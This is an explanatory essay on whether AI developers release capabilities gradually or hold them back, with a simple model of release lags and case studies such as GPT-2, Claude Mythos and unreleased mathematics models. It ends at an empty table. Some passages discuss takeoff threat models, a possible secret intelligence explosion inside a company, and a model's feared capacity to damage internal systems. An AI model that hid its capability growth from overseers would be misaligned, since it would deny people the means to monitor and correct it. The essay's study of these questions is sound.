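# Do AI developers release capabilities gradually or hold them back, and why it matters for takeoff

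## What it means to release or hold back a capability

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) build models, test them, use them internally and then decide whether anyone else may use them. Only a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make frontier models, which are the most capable general models at a given time. A public release makes a model available to anyone who will pay for it or download it. Most of what outsiders know about the pace of AI comes from these releases, because they let people try the new model, testers score it and forecasters fit trends to the scores.

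That line may be a poor guide to underlying capability, meaning what the best model inside any developer can do at a given time, released or not. The difference matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If AI systems come to do much of the research that produces better AI systems, they will do it on their developer's own computers, and customers may never see them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies, and some of them to be used only there.

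For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself). The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The public was probably not missing much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable" than its Mythos 5, with no leap like the one between two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never means to sell.

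The accounts had become more dramatic by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to a summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...* (Faisal, 2026), those sources described internal systems far more capable than anything either company had released. The August and November accounts may describe different models, but both are about the internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability between the best internal model and the best public one at the same moment.

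### From training to public release

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights, or parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples, checks its output and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model.

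The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual steps in turning data into an AI product. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train a base model with broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the base model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they add the software that turns the model into a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests.

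Computing power, or compute, limits both what a developer can offer customers and what it can do internally. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for chips. Running the finished model also takes chips, so a developer has to divide its supply between customers and its own research. Many current models also give better answers when they use more compute for intermediate reasoning. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can raise a model's effective capability far above what its training compute would suggest. A company can therefore sell a model and still get more out of the same weights internally by letting it work for longer.

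Internal deployment often begins before a model is finished. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues restrict the term to systems that only the developing organisation can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. Their broader definition is more useful for studying release decisions because a model continues to help its developer after it goes on sale. It also gives a clear starting point for the release lag, which is the time between a model's first internal deployment and its public release.

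Testing overlaps with internal use, and developers then give some models a limited release to selected outside partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations and withheld it from everyone else, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's risk report on the model shows that these stages overlapped, with the company using it heavily while certain customers had access through a research preview and the general public had none.

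A public release can take two forms. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface, so they can add a filter later or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves. Nobody can recall those copies, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts much of the risk analysis before training because the developer cannot revise its choices about data and scale once the weights are out.

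### Delaying, weakening and stopping a model

OpenAI held back its Astra model in two ways within a month. In August 2026 the company paused portions of its work on the model over its possible hacking abilities, but said it would release it eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. In September OpenAI said a broad release would come soon, with the most powerful cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Release dates alone would not show that restriction, because ordinary customers and trusted testers can receive "the same model" on the same day with different capabilities.

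Anthropic had already built the capability in Mythos Preview but delayed its wide release until better safeguards were ready. Seven weeks after the limited release, the company said it had made quick progress on safeguards and planned to offer models of similar ability to all customers within weeks (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026).

Developers can also weaken a capability in the weights themselves, through distillation. They train one model, usually smaller, on the outputs of another, usually stronger. The new model costs less to run and keeps much of the original's skill. One of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large base model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The public would then see a steady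 supply of new products but never have access to the base model.

A company can stop at any stage, and outsiders often can't tell whether it has stopped or is only delaying. Model 2, for example, never had a release date. Other unreleased models may be failed experiments, parts of a later product, or too expensive to serve to millions of people.

### Fast progress and discontinuous progress

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, separates the speed of a takeoff (how quickly capabilities improve) from its continuity (whether they improve along a predictable path), although people often use "fast takeoff" and "sudden takeoff" interchangeably. Under exponential growth, capability doubles at regular intervals, while hyperbolic growth shortens each interval, perhaps from a year to a month to a week. Hyperbolic growth would be extremely fast, but someone who knew the curve could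 have forecast every point on it. Progress can also be slow and discontinuous, as when one unexpected leap interrupts decades of small gains.

AI Impacts, a research group that uses the history of technology to help forecast AI, applies the same distinction to AI that improves AI. Each step in this feedback loop would be only a little faster than the last, so strictly speaking there would be no discontinuity, though people living through it might not care about the difference.

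AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth) measures a discontinuity in years. It extends the past trend on some metric to the date of the new advance, then divides the distance between the advance and the extended line by the yearly progress on the old trend. In an invented example, if chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new program arrived 250 points above the line, the discontinuity would be five years.

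Chess is AI Impacts' own example. The rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. *Historic trends in chess AI* later dated the jump to 2008 and recalculated it as four years, well below the group's ten-year threshold of interest. The ratings rose more than the software improved, because the association began testing some programs on a much faster computer just as Deep Rybka 3, a strong new program, took first place. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the jumps on other rating lists.

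Much larger discontinuities have occurred. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that a search of 37 technological trends found ten events that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace cautions that some of the data are unreliable and that the method involves many judgement calls.

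Another of the ten events is more relevant to AI releases. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but the record for crossing the Atlantic didn't reflect this until a plane could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots managed it in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold in a day. A decision to release a capability can act as the same sort of threshold, turning gradual progress into a sudden jump on a particular metric. Demand can do this too. Grace suspects that the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

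### Christiano's gradual takeoff and Yudkowsky's sudden one

People have argued over whether AI itself will advance gradually since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already be good enough to transform the world. He forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that an earlier system can share nearly all of a later one's design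 and have almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have brains much like ours, but only humans have developed space travel. He thinks a small design change can push AI past a threshold, after which it may improve itself far faster than weaker systems could spread through an economy. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee example is that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are.

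Christiano called his scenario a "slow" takeoff, which has caused much confusion because AI changes the world earlier in it than in a "fast" takeoff. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Release decisions matter to both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's arguments, though neither man was writing mainly about product launches. Christiano's slightly worse AI can transform the wider economy only if people outside the company that built it can use it. One of Yudkowsky's scenarios begins inside a single company, with systems that no customer has tried. If capability grew smoothly but developers kept it to themselves, the world could look to outsiders a lot like the one Yudkowsky expects.

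### Three ways releases could relate to underlying progress

U(t) is the underlying capability at time t, and P(t) is the capability of the best public model at that time. The internal-public gap is U(t) − P(t). The two curves could relate in three broad ways.

Releases may smooth the underlying growth. If a developer makes a large advance but sells it in stages, through weaker versions or restricted features, P rises in smaller steps than U did.

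Releases may exaggerate jumps in U. If a developer lets several modest advances build up and ships them together, P stays flat and then jumps, even though U never did.

Public capability may also track internal capability with a delay. If every model waits the same time L between its first internal deployment and its release, then P(t) = U(t − L), and the public curve is the internal curve shifted later by L. Any discontinuity inside the company therefore reaches the public at full size.

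The answer could differ between companies and change from year to year. Finding it requires some knowledge of U, which outsiders mostly lack. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about their internal deployments. They propose that companies report, at least in broad terms, how their internal models differ from their public ones. They concede that if this information were published, competitors could learn about a new model long before its release or speed up their own internal research in response. They would therefore send the sensitive details only to regulators and auditors.

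Even full access would leave some doubt about a model's capabilities. In its August report, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected increases in capability.

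## How a release schedule changes the progress outsiders see

A developer that improves its models at a steady rate can still appear, from outside, to slow down and then leap ahead, just by changing how long it waits before releasing them.

Let C(t) be the capability of one developer's best internal model at time t. (Underlying capability, U(t), is the highest C among all developers.) The developer makes its i-th public release at time tᵢ, after a release lag of Lᵢ. The model therefore went into internal use at tᵢ − Lᵢ, and if nobody improves or weakens it during the wait, its capability is C(tᵢ − Lᵢ). The jump that the public sees is the difference between this model and the previous one:

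jump = C(tᵢ − Lᵢ) − C(tᵢ₋₁ − Lᵢ₋₁)

If internal capability grows at a constant rate g, this becomes

jump = g × [(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) − (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁)]

or growth multiplied by the release interval minus the change in lag. A lag that never changes, whether it is two weeks or two years, therefore has no effect on the size of the jump.

### A steady developer that seems to leap

Suppose internal capability grows by one unit a month and the developer releases a model every three months. If the lag between building a model and releasing it is constant, each release is 3 units more capable than the last. Now suppose the lag grows by a month with each release, from two months to eight, and the developer then clears the backlog by releasing a model only two months after building it.

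| Month of release | Lag (months) | Internal capability | Public capability | Public jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 15 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 21 | 13 | 2 |
| 24 | 2 | 24 | 22 | 9 |

Internal capability grows by one unit a month throughout, but for a year and a half the public sees a gain of 2 units every three months, and then a single gain of 9. At the earlier public rate, 9 units would take 13.5 months. Only three months have passed since the previous release, so the discontinuity is 10.5 months on AI Impacts' measure, which counts only progress above the old trend.

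The extra capability in the last release is only what the developer had withheld from earlier ones. The six small releases each add two units instead of the usual three, and the last adds nine, six more than usual. Together the seven add 21 units, the same total as seven releases with a constant lag. The schedule changes how far behind the public is in the meantime. The gap between internal and public capability reaches 11 units just before the release in month 24 and falls to 2 immediately after it.

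A shrinking lag makes progress look faster than it is. If the lag fell by a month per release, from eight months to two, the public would see steps of 4 units and might conclude that the developer had sped up. This can't go on for long, because the lag can't fall below zero. A developer can keep lengthening the lag for as long as it likes, but if the lag grew by three months with every release, the public would get the same model each time.

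Outsiders know the size of a jump and the interval before it, but usually not the growth rate or the lags. A step of 9 units after three months could mean that the lag fell by six months, or that the lag stayed the same and internal growth tripled. The next release helps to tell these apart. If it also comes after three months, the step will be 9 units again if growth stayed at the tripled rate, but only 3 if the developer was clearing a backlog. This evidence comes slowly and works only if the lag then stays constant, so direct information about when a model entered internal use is much more useful.

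### Faster growth on a fixed schedule

If the lag stays at two months and the interval at three, but growth rises from one unit a month to two and later to four, the public steps rise from 3 units to 6 and then 12. The gap on release day also rises, from 2 units to 4 and then 8, because more progress happens during the same two-month lag.

In the comments under *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether an AI company could hide a period of extremely fast AI-driven research, its author expects AI's usefulness to look continuous inside the companies and discontinuous outside them if capabilities accelerate while the pace of releases stays about the same. Another commenter replied that predictable, slow acceleration wouldn't feel very discontinuous, and that better AI is not always more useful.

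The commenter seems right about mild acceleration, since people can extrapolate steps that grow by a fifth each time. Hyperbolic growth is harder to keep up with. Suppose capability takes twelve months to double, then six, then three, with the time continuing to halve. A developer that releases every three months makes four releases during the first doubling, two during the second and one during the third. In theory, infinitely many more doublings fit into the three months before the next release, though any real process would hit some limit first. Customers would go in a single step from a model eight times as capable as the first to one at that limit, while the developer's staff would have seen each doubling.

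### Releasing by the calendar or at a threshold

The examples so far assume a calendar rule, under which the developer ships whatever is ready every three months. The developer could instead use a threshold rule and wait until a new model is, say, 3 units better than the last one released. If progress is steady at one unit a month, the two rules give the same schedule, so outsiders could not tell which one the developer was using.

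The calendar rule and the threshold rule produce different release patterns when growth changes. If growth doubles, the calendar rule gives steps of 6 units every three months, and the threshold rule gives steps of 3 units about every six weeks. If growth halves, the calendar rule produces a series of disappointing models, while the threshold rule produces six months without a release. That gap is harder to interpret, since a developer that has made no progress looks the same as one that has made plenty and is withholding it.

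Neither rule splits a sudden leap in capability into smaller steps. If a new training method adds 10 units overnight, a developer that releases at a threshold can release a model immediately, and that model will be at least 10 units better than the last one, because a threshold sets a minimum step size but no maximum. A developer that releases on a calendar may wait up to three months, and its model will also include some ordinary progress made in that time. To make the step smaller, the developer would have to release a deliberately weaker version first.

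Firms in other industries have used both rules. *The Optimal Pace of Product Updates* cites Intel as a company that introduces new generations at regular intervals. A firm like this takes sales from its previous generation too early and spends heavily on development if it moves too fast, and it misses what customers would have paid for better technology if it waits too long. Many prominent open-source projects have switched from releasing when certain features are finished to releasing on set dates, according to *Release Early, Release Often and Release on Time*.

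*Optimizing Product Launches in the Presence of Strategic Consumers* models a firm that pays a fixed cost for each launch and whose customers buy an upgrade only if that is better for them than waiting. When customers all value the product equally and the firm announces nothing in advance, it launches a new version each time the technology has improved by the same amount. Without the launch cost, a firm would have less reason to save up improvements. AI developers also have launch costs, such as testing each model before release, and a rise in those costs would tend to make releases rarer and larger.

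### Skipped generations and versions in between

Suppose the developer keeps its two-month lag but cancels one release. The next model arrives after six months and is 6 units better than the last. People would probably call this a leap, since it is twice the usual step, but the model is exactly on the old trend line. AI Impacts' method would find no discontinuity, because removing one point from a line does not move the others. The 9-unit step in the table was different because it came after only three months, which put the model well above the line outsiders would have drawn.

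Skipping a generation still leaves the public further behind. Just before the delayed model appears, the gap between internal and public models is 8 units, compared with 5 in the ordinary schedule.

Releasing a version in between has the opposite effect. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is an example. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI releases GPT-5*, people had used the name "GPT-5" to mean the next generation of AI since GPT-4 came out, but the model was not a step change over its rivals or OpenAI's own recent models. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) found that its gain over o3, which OpenAI had released that April, was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

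But GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI compared the gains between generations by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in about half its attempts. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. Both gains fit the long-run trend.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its customers already had most of the improvement since GPT-4. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests that give each model a score) into one scale. On that scale, OpenAI's best score rose by 23.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Models released in between supplied 21.3 of those points, including 7.6 on the day in September 2024 when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 added 2.5 points, less than the uncertainty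 in the score of the model it replaced. Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have experienced all 23.8 points as one jump.

### Several developers at once

Most outsiders care about the best model they can get, whoever makes it. Suppose three equally capable developers have the same lag and each release a model every three months, with their releases staggered one month apart. Each developer's models still improve in steps of 3 units, but the best public model improves by 1 unit every month. If all three released on the same day, the best public model would instead improve by 3 units every three months.

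The rivals also have to be close in capability. If two developers are level and alternate, with a release every month and a half, each release raises the public frontier by 1.5 units. If the second developer is one unit behind, its releases raise the frontier by only half a unit, and the leader's raise it by 2.5. Once the second is 1.5 units behind, its releases add nothing, and the public sees the leader's full 3-unit steps again.

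A close rival can even hide the 9-unit jump in the table. If a second developer has the same internal capability but has always kept its lag at two months, the model it releases in month 23 is at 21 units. The first developer's release of a 22-unit model a month later then raises the public frontier by only 1 unit, though customers who use only the first developer's models still see the full jump. The rival has this effect only while it keeps releasing models. If both companies lengthen their lags together, perhaps because the same government review holds them up, neither releases the intermediate models and the public frontier jumps when the review ends.

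Epoch AI's index contains examples of this splitting. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro beat the company's previous best model by 7.2 points, about six months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year. But it raised the frontier by only 2.8 points, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 Pro six weeks earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat the company's best public model by 4.8 points but raised the frontier by only 0.8, a margin too small to distinguish from measurement error.

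As more companies compete, outsiders should see smaller and more frequent steps. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted the flagship releases of seven developers and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. Segreto attributes much of this drop to new companies, since each company still takes a month or two between releases. The Decoder, drawing on Epoch AI's data, reported that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that the lead has since changed 17 times, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. The jumps from one leader to the next have also become smaller. All of this could happen without any company's internal progress becoming smoother.

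Frequent releases can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that a faster cadence "mechanically looks like faster progress". As a check, Epoch fitted its curves to data in which a straight line joins each record-setting model to the next, so that extra releases along the line change nothing. Its main conclusions held. This method corrects for the frequency of releases but not for a changing lag. In the earlier example, it would turn the 9-unit step into three months of growth at 3 units a month, four and a half times the previous public rate, and the fitted curve couldn't show that the developer had merely shortened its wait before release.

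### Researchers who stop at the record

Researchers also choose how much of an advance to show. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt looks at ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs. Record scores improved fairly smoothly for years, even though only a few inventions seemed to account for the improvement and each might have been expected to cause a sudden jump.

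Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers during training. Greenblatt considers it a relatively large advance, and thinks removing it would greatly harm current models even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it reduced the record error only from 4.94% to 4.82%, where an error means that the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. On this account, the researchers probably stopped tuning once they had the new record they needed to make their case. Other people could then use the technique to set the next few records. This is a threshold rule with a very low threshold, just above the best score so far.

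ImageNet is only one example of progress in small steps, and Greenblatt names an exception. Residual networks, which let signals skip over layers, seem to have beaten the record by a wide margin because it was easy to do so. Another explanation for the small steps is that scores were already near the maximum, so even a large advance couldn't raise them much. A commenter pointed out that ImageNet's labels contain errors, and that above 90% accuracy the real progress was happening elsewhere.

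Developers can also narrowly beat a record by putting effort into the benchmark itself. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats AI companies as competitors, each with a model whose true quality is hidden and whose score the company can raise by working on that benchmark. A company whose model is slightly worse can therefore still set a record. Small, regular gains at the top of a leaderboard may partly reflect how much effort each company chose to put into the test.

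Greenblatt urged caution about applying this to the last steps before a major threshold, such as AI with human-level breadth, because incentives could be very different when far more money is at stake. A commenter who broadly agreed added that record-chasing puts more points on a curve without preventing a discontinuity. On this view, the first few inventions in a technology tend to be the abrupt ones. Early aircraft went quite suddenly from short hops to real flights, whereas a new airliner is only a little better than the last. If general AI comes from a few new ideas, its early progress would also be abrupt, even if older benchmarks had improved smoothly.

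The main reply is that AI is already a mature technology, with many people competing to make tiny improvements. If developers can reach general AI by scaling up existing methods, a jump would need some other cause, such as a sudden decision to spend far more, and it isn't clear why companies wouldn't have spent the money earlier. A further comment conceded that a simple and powerful idea might still be undiscovered, though heavily funded fields usually seem to search thoroughly for such ideas.

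Greenblatt's follow-up, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, considers why the underlying progress might be smooth. Different people may improve many parts of a system at the same time, or a field may make so many small discoveries that they average out. These explanations would apply to C(t), the curve inside the company, even if nobody published anything.

The record-chasing explanation applies only to work meant for release, where researchers stop early because a narrow win is enough for a paper or a launch. If a company instead uses a new technique to speed up its own research, it benefits from every further improvement, so its staff have good reason to keep tuning long after they pass the public record.

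## How long AI developers have held models before release

Developers rarely publish when a model went into internal use, so outsiders have to estimate most release lags from other dates. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. The company therefore held the model for two to five months if Amodei meant the first release, or six to nine months if he meant the second.

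The measured lag before release depends as much on the starting point as on the model. The lag is longer when counted from the end of pretraining than from first internal use, because much of the post-training usually happens in between. For several well-known models, outsiders know neither date, only when the developer first acknowledged that the model existed. Counting from that day usually underestimates the lag.

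### From GPT-2 to o1

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news articles, in February 2019, but released only a small version. The company said people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI therefore held the full model for nine months after announcing it, and somewhat longer after it first worked. The public received one advance in four steps, so GPT-2 is an early and clear case of a release schedule smoothing progress.

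Google held its chatbots for much longer. It announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 and let some people try a restricted version from August 2022. Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA, opened to a waiting list in March 2023, 22 months after LaMDA was announced and four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's managers had told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

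Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it, saying it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It launched Claude in March 2023, about a year later, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A release timed like this adds little to the public frontier, even if the model was a large advance when it was trained.

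GPT-4 came out in the same month. According to Buck and Anders's essay *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pretraining it about seven months before release. OpenAI said it had spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running a version of it in February for people on a waiting list. The lag between first internal use and release was presumably shorter than seven months, but outsiders can't say by how much.

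Buck and Anders give ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They count from November 2023, by which time an internal project called Q* existed, to the release in September 2024. This measures something different from the GPT-4 figure, because Q* was an early form of the work and OpenAI may have trained the released version of o1 much later. The ten months are closer to how long OpenAI kept to itself the method of using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve a model's step-by-step reasoning. Buck, who drafted the essay, had also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method, so some of the secrecy may have been accidental.

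### The olympiad model that GPT-5 did not include

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model had solved the first five of the six problems. Only 67 of that year's 630 human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*.

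Shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to lower expectations. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, quotes him as writing that the company didn't plan to release a model with this mathematical ability "for many months". GPT-5 came out in early August without it. An outsider who judged OpenAI's mathematical abilities by GPT-5 that month would have underestimated them, though OpenAI had disclosed the gap in advance.

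OpenAI gave ordinary reasons for the delay. Jerry Tworek, a researcher there, said that the model was still in development and that public releases now have to be highly polished, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, the team's three researchers say the project began a few months before the contest, so the lag began some time between the spring and July of 2025.

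The end of this lag is harder to date. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, nearly five months after the olympiad announcement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025) reports that one version solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, an industry record. A record on one test doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 could have won the medal, so five months is only a plausible figure for OpenAI's own lag.

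The public didn't have to wait for OpenAI, though. *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025), published on 27 November, described an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had achieved gold-medal scores on the same contest. The model came out a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement. The two companies' models were equals only in mathematics, because DeepSeek's was a mathematics specialist, while Altman had presented OpenAI's as part of its main push towards general intelligence.

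### Six weeks, three and a half months, or nine months for Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates of any frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and safety tests published with the model, states that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. The first early version went into internal use on 24 February.

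On 7 April, six weeks later, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It said it had decided against general release largely because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had not required this decision.

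On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a new restricted model, with extra safeguards. Anthropic told users of Mythos Preview to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. On that basis, 105 days passed between staff first having Mythos Preview and the public getting a model about as good.

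Other sources counted differently. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the interval at less than three months, counting from the limited release in April. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* complained that Mythos had been in internal use for four months and was still not public. Its author counts from 24 February and disregards access for selected partners, which he or she thinks brings few of the benefits of a public release. The public couldn't use Fable 5 at the time either, because US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw it for almost three weeks.

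Anthropic has never released the Mythos models themselves to the public. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the latest of them was still restricted to vetted organisations in November, although the company had added about 150 organisations to the original group. If only models named Mythos count, the lag had passed nine months and was still growing.

Three and a half months seems the best estimate of the lag for most kinds of work. Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. In those sessions the public model performs like the restricted one. For hacking, the lag hasn't ended. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so the ability that made Anthropic hold Mythos back in April did not reach the general public in June.

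The lag before a release is also a poor guide to how far the release advances the public frontier. Fable 5, for example, barely raised the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview a striking leap in April, but if Fable 5 was about equal to it, other public models had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview's general ability by June.

By the end of the wait, Anthropic had the new safeguards and also a cheaper product, Fable 5, which cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview.

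### The mathematics models of autumn 2026

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the roughly 90-year-old question of whether the equations for smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that they can and gives a proof that a computer can check. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, reported that the model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship, and that roughly 10,000 copies had worked on the proof in parallel.

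Exactly when OpenAI began using this model is unknown. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account. OpenAI heard on 1 September that someone had solved two famous problems, and set its agents to work partly because of a "step change" in its internal model's performance. The agents had the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, so the work began on 1 or 2 September. Staff had already noticed the step change by then, so they had been using or testing the model for some time before that.

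Even the date of the first prompt was hard to obtain. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with a colleague at Anthropic, asked OpenAI when its effort had begun. He says the company did not answer directly for some time, then agreed that it had sent the first prompt within the previous few days. Buckmaster had a strong personal interest in the date and direct contact with the people involved, both of which most outsiders who want to measure a lag lack.

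In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by a model it had not released (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). This was the same model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof; OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, links to that work as its description of the "internal frontier model" behind the papers. According to the announcement, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive tier of the company's public chatbot. This is more telling than the Navier–Stokes proof, which took 10,000 copies of the model several days, because subscribers can buy three hours of Pro. The advantage behind most of the papers therefore came from the unreleased model rather than from extra computing.

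OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the mathematics model responsibly. Its releases up to early November included GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. That makes Sol weaker than the mathematics model, which is more capable than Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed later in November, but it is unclear whether it matches the mathematics model, which Mills was still calling unreleased on 24 November. If no equally capable model was public by then, the lag had already lasted at least twelve weeks.

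The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November also came from an unreleased model. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used a "research" version of Claude to prove the conjecture, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The lag can't be measured in this case, because there is no date for the model's first internal use and no public model known to match it. But the case does establish that in November Anthropic's staff had a model, unavailable to customers, that was good enough to help settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

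Outsiders know about both models because the companies wanted to publish the theorems. A model that only writes code or runs experiments inside its developer leaves no comparable public evidence. The number of unreleased models is also a poor guide to how capable they are. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) mentions that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Many of those could have been tests, variants or old versions.

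### The lags side by side

The table gives the earliest date on record where the developer has not disclosed when internal use began.

| Model | First internal use | Limited release | Public release | Lag, and where the count starts | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
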